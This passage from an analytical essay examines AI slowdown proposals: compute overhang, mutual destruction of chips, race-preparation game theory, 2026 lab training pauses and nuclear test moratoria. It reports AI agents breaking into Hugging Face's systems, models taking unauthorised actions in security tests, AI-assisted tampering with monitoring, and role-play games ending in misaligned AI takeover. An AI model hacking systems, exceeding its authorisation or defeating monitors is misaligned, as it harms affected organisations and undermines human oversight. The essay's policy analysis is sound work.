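The forecast fivefold annual growth in chips is twice the recent growth rate of chip sales that Epoch AI reports. AI 2040 also forecasts that AI and robots will expand the economy enormously. At the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, compute would be only 16 times as large after three years, and the explosion would take about 53 days.

The problem remains after all of these corrections, since even five weeks would give governments very little time to respond to something that would otherwise have taken a year. The calculation also assumes that developers start from the same level of capability in each case, but under the plan they would start from a higher one and have less progress left to make.

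The compute overhang, as the earlier sections measured it, might stay small under Plan A, because developers would train larger models as they got more chips. Davidson worries about something closer to the older meaning of "overhang". Companies could divert chips from customers and safety research to run huge numbers of AI researchers and their experiments.

Algorithmic improvements would accumulate as well. Companies would have to publish the algorithms they found, including those the consortium banned, so a country or company that broke the agreement would have a ready list of forbidden improvements. Davidson thinks these could give it a large advantage almost instantly. Some of them would probably need a new training run first, which could take weeks, but others might work on existing models.

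He also points out that during the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would have enough chips and software to start an explosion. Each might fear that another was about to start one and be tempted to go first.

### Who should worry about the extra speed

The objection matters least to people who are already very pessimistic. If an intelligence explosion at the ordinary speed is 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times as fast cannot make things much worse. The objection matters most to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks compute is too scarce for a software-driven explosion to happen by default. The plan would supply the missing compute, and if it then broke down, that could set off an explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

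People between these extremes can compare the risks directly. Suppose the agreement has a 50% chance of breaking down, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it holds and R if it breaks down. The total risk with the agreement is

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × R

Even if R is 100%, the total risk with the agreement is 52.5%. Anyone who thinks the risk without an agreement is higher than that should prefer the agreement, however fast the intelligence explosion after a breakdown would be. For someone who thinks the risk without an agreement is 10%, the agreement increases the risk if R is above 15%.

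*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95% chance of a "great future" if governments carry out a ten-year version of the plan well, and 20% with no slowdown. If half of all attempts broke down and every breakdown ended badly, the chance would still be 47.5%, more than twice the 20%. By these estimates, the overhang is a reason to improve the plan but not to reject it. Davidson, who is sympathetic to the plan overall and calls its basic logic sound, seems to reach a similar view from a different starting point. But the comparison depends heavily on the 20% estimate, and many AI researchers would put the chance of a great future without a slowdown much higher.

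The same essay concedes that more compute could easily make a failed slowdown riskier than no slowdown, and treats preparing to destroy the new chips as essential.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI 2040 plan's safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction, meaning that each side can destroy the other's new computing capacity if the agreement breaks down. Kokotajlo recommends combining two methods. First, new chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. Second, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its new ones in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could easily defend these sites, and Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips before the rival captured them. New chip factories and robots would also be in zones that the rival could easily destroy.

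Data centres further from the rival would be harder to attack. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that the two sides might then fight over them, that one side might seize and keep its own, or that neither side would bother to destroy them.

Each country would keep some chips in "cold storage", where the threat would not apply to them, in proportions that reflect the balance before the agreement. Davidson gives the shares as 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. After a breakdown, both sides would return to roughly their old positions, and an intelligence explosion would again take about a year instead of days. A government that expected its rival to retaliate would therefore gain little by breaking the agreement.

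Retaliation is also meant to hurt the country that carries it out, which would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Kokotajlo does not want governments to destroy each other's chips over a tariff. For example, a Chinese company might begin work on AI that learns continually on the job, which might break existing safety techniques. American officials might object and threaten trade restrictions, but they would destroy the data centres only if they were truly terrified.

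Davidson doubts the safeguard for three reasons, the first of which is that the rival may not have time to respond. If detecting a violation, deciding what to do and destroying the chips took a total of a week, then under the fivefold rule the rival would act about halfway through an explosion in 2033. In 2040 the explosion would have ended days before the rival acted. With the square root, the response would come a fifth of the way through in 2033 but still too late in 2040. Only in the fourth-root case would a week be fast enough in both years. The uncertainty about speed therefore matters much more for whether anyone could stop an explosion than for whether the explosion would be alarming.

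On detection, Kokotajlo replies that companies would publish activity logs from their research data centres in real time. Rival companies, academics and other governments could read them, so they would notice a violation much sooner than inspectors who visited once a month. Davidson expects a determined violator to tamper with the monitoring first, perhaps with the help of millions of AI systems searching for weaknesses. He suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards against helping with such tampering.

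A larger stock of chips also makes small gaps in monitoring matter more. One of the plan's authors estimates that a competent Chinese secret project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. If it could still divert that share after the stock had grown 100-fold, it would have half as much compute as the whole world had when the agreement began.

Davidson's second doubt is whether a country could destroy the chips quickly enough. The violator might have disabled the codes, or have troops ready to fly in and defend its data centres. It could also save copies of its newest models and methods before losing the chips, and so start the next race with a lead. A third major power would complicate things further. If only China could reach some European data centres, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

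His greatest concern is that a government able to retaliate might choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because a would-be attacker expects the other side to strike back, but under the plan the same fear could stop the victim of a violation from punishing the violator. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could join the race with its data centres intact. Retaliating would also widen the American lead in compute. By 2040 the plan gives the United States 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, a ratio of roughly two to one, which would become ten to one if only cold storage survived.

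China would still gain time by retaliating, because the United States would have too few chips left for a rapid explosion. But that gain would last only if China also destroyed the new factories and robots, since the United States could otherwise rebuild quickly. Davidson concludes that both countries would have to be willing to lose most of their physical economies, which he thinks is unlikely. He notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and that the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

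In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo accepts that the bluff might fail. In his scenario, a new American president favours AI, and companies claim to have a safe path to superintelligence after real progress in safety research. Other governments are doubtful but not frightened enough to wreck their own economies, so the United States goes ahead. He thinks this would still be much better than the world's current path, because people would have had several more years to understand AI and criticise the companies' safety arguments. He expects rivals would destroy the chips if they feared that the United States would use superintelligence to conquer the world.

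His reply works best for a breakout in the open, after a long argument. It is weaker against a secret one, where officials might have a few days to decide on uncertain evidence. They would have more to lose by retaliating if the economy depended more on AI, and less time to decide if there were more chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related criticism, that the plan describes in detail how governments would see each other's compute but contains no actual procedures for making decisions.

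The AI Futures Project has also tested the idea in about ten role-playing exercises that began with the United States and China in favour of a deal. On average, these went much better than exercises without one. But in roughly two of them, the players limited the compute for AI development without making research transparent, and safety research made little progress. A new administration then lifted the limits, developers very quickly built superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. Ten games are weak evidence of how governments would act, but experienced players found this kind of collapse plausible.

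Davidson suggests overcoming hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy a large part of two economies before a human had checked it.

### Scaling software instead of chips

Davidson's main alternative is for governments to ban new data centres and chip factories, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If such an agreement broke down in 2033, developers would start with roughly the chips they had in 2030, and building more would take a year or more. An explosion might be somewhat faster than in 2030 because of the better software, but nothing like 25 times as fast.

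He sees two serious drawbacks. Efficient software may depend on kinds of reasoning that people cannot read, so this way of raising capabilities is probably less safe while the agreement holds. Better software would also reach secret projects more easily than chips would. Stronger security could limit leaks, as could favoring algorithms that work only on very large clusters or software that runs badly on other people's chips.

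One reader of Forethought's newsletter replied that good enough verification would deal with most of the problems with mutual destruction, and that scaling software seemed meaningfully worse than scaling hardware. Davidson is unsure which is safer. He leans towards starting with software because governments could switch to adding chips later, but would find it very hard to give up valuable existing data centres.

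Kokotajlo makes almost the opposite argument about reversibility. He says people can destroy chips but cannot uninvent an algorithm, so each improvement in software would permanently raise what AI systems could do. Software progress would also be harder to stop if the systems began to improve themselves. Both of them have a point. A build-up of chips can be undone physically, though perhaps not politically, while an algorithm that many people know cannot be taken back.

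The strength of the case for adding chips therefore depends on whether governments would actually destroy them. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI 2040 team's reply to another critic, lists Davidson's criticism among the constructive ones. Kokotajlo also told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a version of the plan that banned new data centres and allowed more progress in algorithms.

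## Why a known end date invites preparation to race

If a halt has an expiry date, every developer can plan for it from the first day, whereas only some will be ready if an agreement breaks down without warning. Most of that planning would be lawful, because a halt forbids only some kinds of work.

### Preparing without breaking the rules

Suppose governments stop all training runs above a set size for exactly three years, but do not restrict research or chip production. A developer that wants to be first when the halt ends can plan backward from that date. The lead times in the table are rough and follow Epoch AI's estimates.

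| Time before the end date | What the developer can do | Value if governments extend the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 years | Start a very large data centre and its power supply | High, because it can serve customers |
| The whole period | Buy and generate training data, and bank ideas that work on small models | High, because both improve permitted models |
| 6 to 12 months | Order chips, and hire engineers who have managed large runs | High for the chips, low for the engineers |
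| Last few months | Connect the chips as one training cluster, and rehearse with short runs below the limit | Low |
| Last weeks | Settle the design of the first run, and move customers to other chips | None |

Developers would do much of this preparation without a known end date, since customers pay for computing capacity and better methods improve small models too. A known date adds preparation that is useful only if it is timed for a particular day. No company would turn customers away to free its chips for a training run that might be years off, but it might do so for a run that could lawfully begin next Monday.

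AI systems can do a growing share of the research that developers save up during a halt to use afterward. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run, but only 35% of attempts to launch one. Developers could still use these agents during a halt on new models.

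A developer that has accumulated chips also has a choice to make on the day the halt ends. In Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a lab normally gives half of its compute to capability research. If it starts τ months late, it can repeat its original schedule with a smaller share:

share needed = x₀ × e^(−Gτ)

Here x₀ is the usual share and G is the monthly growth rate of the lab's compute. With compute doubling every six months, a lab that starts a year late needs only one-eighth of its compute, instead of the usual half, to reach each milestone exactly a year late. It could move the other three-eighths to safety research, or keep the full half on capability research and start at twice the old speed. A lab with no rivals would lose little by choosing safety, but one that expects a rival to choose speed may feel it has to do the same.

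### How followers close the gap

A halt holds back only developers who have reached its limit. If the limit is set at the current frontier, everyone below it can keep training larger models until they reach it too.

If American labs halted, Chinese labs might catch up within about a year. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind. They stay that close partly by training on the output of American models, adopting methods that American labs have already proven and buying similar training material more cheaply. Without this help, ChinaTalk thinks, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. When the leaders stop, followers soon run out of new work to copy, so closing the gap should take longer than six to seven months. Consistent with this, an AI Futures Project estimate that Gan cites puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months but says a rival would need about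 a year to catch up if the leader's frontier stopped advancing.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited compute or automated research. American labs would still advance under those limits. A complete three-year halt would give followers far more time than they need to catch up by either estimate. The leaders would keep some advantages, including more chips, unpublished methods and staff who have managed the largest runs. But they would no longer have a better model, and more developers would be ready to race.

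A narrow lead can make the leader less careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

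Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader then chooses

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the follower would gain by cutting its own precautions and winning. With e at 0.8, a lead of 0.6 allows the leader a safety level of 0.75, which means a 25% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the chance of disaster is 75%.

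The model doesn't include a halt, and real precautions don't trade off against speed as neatly as they do in the model. But it gives a reason to worry about a halt that leaves rivals evenly matched, unless the halt also reduces their enmity. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Inspectors who check for cheating might therefore do some harm if their reports also reveal how close the race is.

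### A game with two developers

Preparing to race can be the sensible choice for each developer even if all of them would prefer that nobody prepared. Suppose two developers, A and B, are level when a halt begins. Leading after it ends is worth 10 to each, and preparing subtracts 2 from a developer's payoff. If only one prepares, it has a 90% chance of leading. If both or neither prepare, each has a 50% chance. The table gives A's expected payoff first and B's second.

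| | B holds back | B prepares |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **A prepares** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A gets 7 by preparing and 5 by holding back. If B prepares, A gets 3 by preparing and 1 by holding back. Preparing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both prepare and get 3 each, though each would get 5 if both held back. Their chances of leading are the same as if neither had spent anything.

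These payoffs leave out the danger of a rushed restart. Suppose each developer's preparation also lowers both payoffs by d, because it makes an accident more likely. If d is 1, a developer still does better by preparing, getting 6 instead of 5 if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival prepares. If d is above 2, holding back is better in both cases and the dilemma disappears. So a developer that fears an accident enough will hold back without any agreement. But it counts only the harm it expects to suffer itself, and most of the people an accident would hurt are outside AI companies.

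An agreement could move both developers from 3 to 5. Anthropic's Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He defines pacing as taking adequate time to make models safe while training continues, and does not propose a halt. He says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, probably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.

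### How a known last day undoes cooperation

Developers would face this choice repeatedly during a halt. A three-year halt can be modeled as 12 quarters, with the payoffs above applying to each quarter. (In reality most of the prize comes at the end, so this model treats each quarter of preparation as securing part of it.) Because the choice repeats, each developer can hold back for as long as its rival does and threaten to prepare in every later quarter if the rival prepares. Each developer gets 60 if both hold back for all 12 quarters and 36 if both prepare throughout, so the threat gives each some reason to hold back.

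The threat of punishment loses its force if both developers know that quarter 12 is the last. Neither can punish the other afterwards, so both prepare in that quarter. In quarter 11, both know that the rival will prepare in quarter 12 whatever happens now, so they gain nothing by holding back and prepare then as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. Game theorists call this backward induction, and here it implies that both developers prepare from the first day.

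People do not usually follow this logic all the way. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker (1986) had people play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 25 times. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end of a game, and in later games they tended to stop sooner. AI developers would go through a halt only once, so they might hold back for most of it. But they would have expert advisers and far more at stake than players in a laboratory.

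Lead times are a more solid reason to expect early preparation. A data centre that takes two to three years to build will be ready for the end of a three-year halt only if construction starts in the first year. Developers must therefore make their most expensive decision near the beginning, when they know least about what their rivals will do. Later in the halt, the same lead times help limit the race, because a developer that has not started building a year before the end cannot finish a very large site in time. It could still rent capacity, hire people and rehearse.

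### When nobody knows the last day

If the end is uncertain, backward induction has no last quarter to start from, and the threat to stop holding back can work. Whether it does depends on three payoffs from the game:

- T is what a developer gets by preparing while its rival holds back, which is 7.
- R is what each gets if both hold back, which is 5.
- P is what each gets if both prepare, which is 3.

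It also depends on δ, the weight a developer gives to the next quarter compared with this one. δ is the chance that the halt lasts another quarter, reduced a little further if the developer is impatient. A developer that always holds back, and whose rival does the same, can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

If it prepares now, it gets T once, and then P in every later quarter because the rival responds:

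T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the payoffs above, δ has to be at least (7 − 5) / (7 − 3), or 0.5, for holding back to be worth at least as much as preparing. For a perfectly patient developer, if the halt has a 90% chance of continuing each quarter, holding back is worth 50 and preparing 34. If the chance is 40%, holding back is worth 8.3 and preparing 9.

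This assumes that the rival notices within a quarter. If it takes k quarters to notice, the preparing developer gets T in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). With a delay of one year, δ must be at least 0.84, and with a delay of two years, at least 0.92. If the developer is perfectly patient, this means the halt must be expected to last at least another 19 months or another three years, respectively. Uncertainty about the end therefore deters preparation much less when the preparation is secret, as it was before the Soviet Union returned to nuclear testing in 1961.

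Even when the condition holds, restraint is possible but not guaranteed. If each developer expects the other to prepare, both still do best by preparing. An uncertain end also gives a nervous developer a reason to stay ready at all times, since the halt might collapse next week. And once developers can see that the requirement for lifting a halt is about to be met, they effectively know the end date.

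### Visible preparation, lasting penalties and gamed conditions

Large-scale preparation is hard to hide, which weakens the argument against known dates. Satellites can photograph data centres, and a few companies make nearly all the chips. But an observer can't easily tell a data centre meant for customers from one meant for a restart, and satellite images don't reveal ideas or plans for training runs. Seeing a rival build may also prompt a developer to do the same.

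Penalties can also outlast the halt. Backward induction works only if actions in the last quarter have no later consequences, but developers will still need licences, chips and customers after the end date. Suppose regulators detect forbidden preparation with probability q and impose a penalty worth F, perhaps by making the offender wait six months longer than everyone else. If qF is more than 2, holding back is the best reply in every quarter of the game, including the last. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to be worth more than 4, which is less than half the value of leading. However, regulators could punish only what the rules forbid, and everything in the preparation table is lawful under a halt that covers only the largest runs.

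Ending a halt when a condition is met, instead of on a fixed date, does not remove the incentive to prepare. Developers have a reason to try to influence the condition, and their aims may differ. A leader losing its lead wants regulators to find the condition met soon, while a follower that is still catching up may want them to wait. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme for frontier developers in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause. Other developers pause related work too, and they resume only after meeting safety thresholds. Although the scheme sets no end date, it gives every developer an interest in who writes the tests, how strict they are and who marks the results.

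Written safety reports may be even easier to manipulate than tests. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping another that it treats as the real one. He thinks such reports work only as long as companies honour their spirit.

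A known end date lets labs prepare to race, but it is at least easy to check, while a condition for ending the halt is easier to manipulate. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner prefers conditions. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means labs giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

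In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training more than once. These pauses are the closest thing so far to a test of how developers behave around the end of a halt, though they are a small test.

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company stopped reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to secure its research environments and expand monitoring.

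OpenAI instead decided to keep its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until smaller-scale training and evaluations had produced more evidence that its models were safe. OpenAI was the only judge of that evidence, and it restarted the run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Some training of its Astra models had continued during the hold in environments that met the new standards.

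OpenAI did not return to its old way of working afterwards. It estimated that the new monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored, and said that higher security standards had significantly delayed frontier research. This is more consistent with Heninger's claim that other rules tend to replace a ban than with a sudden burst of progress.

The pause of 20 September was broader. OpenAI said it would stop training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, with some exceptions, and the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models...* (2026) reported that it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI again judged for itself when the condition was met, which took 11 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the pause. This shows that rivals do not wait, though not that Anthropic was taking advantage,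 since it had probably planned the release long before.

OpenAI's research continued in the meantime. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Documented workweeks on safety and alignment also rose 77% between January and September.

### Anthropic's pause and its delay of pretraining

At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed its own partial pause. It had stopped its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring tools. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and similar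 work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Those criteria for staff were more specific than the condition OpenAI gave for its largest run.

Neither company could stop for long without worrying about the other. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave for a better model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Rules can be predictable without a predictable end date, since companies could know exactly what would end a halt without knowing when.

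Anthropic's next stop had both a date and a condition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing it down. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Rivals therefore know the earliest date the run can start, but not the actual one.

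Much of what Anthropic did in the meantime would also help it prepare. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was improving its reinforcement-learning environments and pretraining data to make its models better aligned, had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Better data and more secure clusters may make the next model safer, but they may also make it stronger or help the run go more smoothly. An outsider would find it hard to tell which purpose a given week of work served.

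*Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, an article in the Russian magazine *Profile*, reports a footnote in which Amodei says smaller-scale work will recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it. If he is right, the outcome will fall between the snap-back model, in which Anthropic would lose no time, and the resumption model, in which it would lose all six weeks.

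Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon and claimed first place on an independent index of coding agents. Google must have trained Neon before Amodei announced the delay. Anthropic had mentioned the delay in an investor filing on 26 October, but that was also too late to have influenced Neon much. The releases are therefore evidence that Google did not slow down, but not that it sped up in response.

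Six weeks is a large part of a leader's advantage. According to Amodei, quoted in Daily Sabah, only a few months usually separate the top American companies, and their lead over the main Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would erase up to half of that lead. A delay also sets a company back further when progress is fast. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by the testing organisation METR that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay would lose about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier.

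Outsiders cannot confirm how long the delay was. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Its author still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. Anthropic had also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Independent evaluators working inside the company could check future dates, and Anthropic has begun to admit some. But thezvi writes that AI companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

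### Why pauses of weeks say little about overhang

These pauses were too short for much overhang to accumulate. If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, it grows by about 6% in 11 days, 8% in two weeks and 26% in six weeks. Six weeks of growth adds a tenth of a step of capability, which is too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between one model and the next.

Each pause also covered only part of one company's work, and most of its researchers carried on. Rivals kept advancing the frontier, so a company coming back from a pause could learn from models newer than its own, which no leader could do after a worldwide halt.

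The pauses are better evidence about incentives. Both companies mostly tied their pauses to conditions rather than dates, and each judged for itself whether it had met them. Only Anthropic's delay gave rivals a provisional date well in advance, and six weeks was hardly enough time for a rival to build anything new. A halt that expired after three years would give every developer time for all the preparation in the table, and no company has yet had to decide whether to hold back for that long.

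## What happened when nuclear limits ended

No AI developer has reached the end of a long halt, but states with nuclear programmes have. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing bombs in 1958 and started again in 1961. The United States and Russia kept a treaty limit on deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. Iran accepted a deal whose limits were due to end in stages, but the deal collapsed before most of them ended.

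### How the test moratorium began

On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests from 31 October, and invited the Soviet Union to talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. Because the date was known, American crews rushed to fire 37 tests in Nevada in the last seven weeks before it, and the Soviet Union went on testing until 3 November. Time's *Nuclear Tests Stop* reported that the American and British commitment was for one year, on conditions that included no detectable Soviet explosions.

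The moratorium on nuclear testing was due to expire on 31 October 1959, but Eisenhower extended it to 31 December to give the talks more time. The Soviet Union then said it would not test until another country did. Time magazine pointed out that this left the United States to choose between taking a propaganda loss by resuming tests and letting the suspension continue. Nelson Rockefeller, governor of New York, publicly urged a return to testing so that the country would not fall behind.

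Two days before the extended moratorium on nuclear testing was due to expire, Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared the United States "free to resume" testing. He promised to announce any resumption in advance, and said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. In 1960 and 1961, Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 experiments with real bomb components. The experiments released too little nuclear energy for the government to count them as tests.

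Nobody resumed testing when the date passed, because each side thought that whoever went first would take the blame. Backward induction would have predicted a race to resume by that day. The halt continued for another 20 months with no end date and no written agreement. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961.

### Soviet preparation and the tests of 1961

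The Geneva talks resumed on 21 March 1961, and Britain and the new Kennedy administration brought concessions. Australia's prime minister, Robert Menzies, listed some of them in *Statement by the Prime Minister*. The Western powers would accept as few as 12 inspections a year in each nuclear country instead of a fixed 20, and 19 control posts on Soviet territory instead of 21.

By then the Soviet government had probably lost interest. In the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), dated 7 September, American intelligence analysts placed the change in early spring and thought that military pressure to test had been growing. The State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) says the most urgent technical motive was probably defence against missiles, and also mentions very large and very small bombs and better use of scarce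 nuclear material.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, describes the decision in his memoirs. On 10 July Khrushchev told a meeting of leading weapons scientists that tests would resume in the autumn. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that this would help the United States more, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The Soviet Union announced the resumption on the night of 30 August and carried out the first new test on 1 September.

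The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests by 4 November, nearly one a day. The largest, on 30 October, released about 50 megatons (the energy of 50 million tons of TNT) and is still the biggest human-made explosion. Sakharov's team had built that bomb in the 16 weeks since the July meeting. Soviet tests in 1961 and 1962 released about 220 megatons, 77% of the total from all the country's tests.

The official lists that the two governments later published show how fast each side returned:

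| Year | US tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 and 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

The Soviet Union averaged 25 tests a year in 1957 and 1958, so it missed about 71 during the 34 months of the halt. In the 16 months after it resumed, it carried out 138, about four times its old pace, and more than made up for the missed tests. The United States had averaged about 55 a year and missed about 157. It resumed at 1.5 times its old pace and had made up roughly a quarter of its missed tests by the end of 1962. In the terms used earlier for AI, the Soviet programme snapped back, while the American one came closer to resuming where it had stopped.

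The number of tests shows how much effort the Soviets made, but not how much their weapons improved. The Berlin crisis was at its height and Khrushchev wanted to frighten his opponents, so he might have ordered a large series even if no backlog had built up. But a country cannot fire 59 tests in nine weeks without a stock of designs and devices ready. According to the September estimate, some of the weapons might already have been in the Soviet arsenal, untested.

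### How ready the United States was

Kennedy ordered a return to underground testing on 5 September, and the first American explosion followed in Nevada ten days later. He said the Soviet Union had resumed testing "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", in a statement that Realtime1960s reprints. Testing could start quickly in Nevada because the site and its crews were still there, but fallout and nearby towns limited the tests there to small explosions.

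Large tests took much longer to resume. They needed ships, aircraft and a remote island base, and Britain had to agree to lend Christmas Island in the Pacific. Kennedy announced in November that preparations had begun. The first test of the Pacific series took place on 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet resumption. The laboratories had kept their scientists and ideas under Eisenhower, but the equipment for large tests had been put to other uses.

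The Soviet head start made no important difference. The September estimate gave a very low chance that development tests would produce new weapons within months. The United States also had more than 20,000 warheads to the Soviet Union's perhaps 2,500, and new Soviet designs did nothing to disable the American ones. Within two years the two countries had signed a test ban.

Falling behind could be harder to recover from in an AI restart race than in a nuclear one. A better bomb has to be produced and mounted on missiles before it changes the military balance, which takes years, but a better model can be used as soon as its developer finishes testing it. If the model speeds up the developer's research, a short lead might grow. However, the first large training run after a halt would take months, whereas the Soviet Union resumed testing the day after the world heard that the moratorium was over.

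Preparation for the 1961 Soviet tests was also easier to hide than preparation for a large training run would be. American analysts could not see well into Soviet weapons laboratories, and they recognised the warning signs in the negotiations only afterwards. But the untested designs that accumulated in those laboratories, and the plans for using them, resemble the part of an AI developer's preparation that is hardest to see.

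### Readiness after the 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how pressure from weapons establishments on both sides to keep testing ended the moratorium and shaped the treaty.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, made their support conditional on four safeguards, and Kennedy promised them to the Senate before it voted:

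- an active programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories, with enough work to keep good scientists
- the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the treaty failed
- better means of detecting violations

The US Senate approved the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19. The government then kept Johnston Atoll, in the Pacific, available as a base in case atmospheric testing resumed. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested in the atmosphere again.

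There is a reasonable argument for crediting the readiness policy. A surprise resumption is most useful when the rival needs eight months to respond, and a side gains little by going first if both can respond within weeks. The Senate also might have rejected the treaty without the safeguards.

But the treaty let both countries carry out hundreds of tests underground. Designers could try most of their new ideas there, so fewer untested ideas built up, and neither side had a strong reason to return to testing in the atmosphere. The public also hated fallout. These factors would explain the treaty's survival at least as well as readiness does.

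Staying ready to resume protects a side from being the only one unprepared, but it means accepting the outcome of the previous section's game in which both sides prepare. It also funds organisations that may want the halt to end. According to Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned*, the weapons laboratories pushed to resume testing from the start of the 1958 moratorium.

Russia has not carried out a full nuclear test since 1990, nor the United States since 1992, but both have kept sites where they could. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, report new construction at Russia's Arctic site, whose commander called it "fully ready" in September 2024. After President Trump said in 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, Russia's defence minister recommended starting preparations for full-scale tests immediately.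 Both countries stayed ready for more than thirty years without a full test, but one ambiguous statement then made that readiness a reason for each side to prepare more.

For AI, readiness would mean keeping experienced engineers, tested software and large clusters through the halt. These all shorten the wait after a restart, so a policy that protects a country against surprise would also make the catch-up faster. Nuclear states could partly separate the two, because a test site has no other use and adds nothing to the arsenal while idle, whereas most AI chips would stay in commercial use throughout the halt.

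### Iran's limits, which were to end in stages
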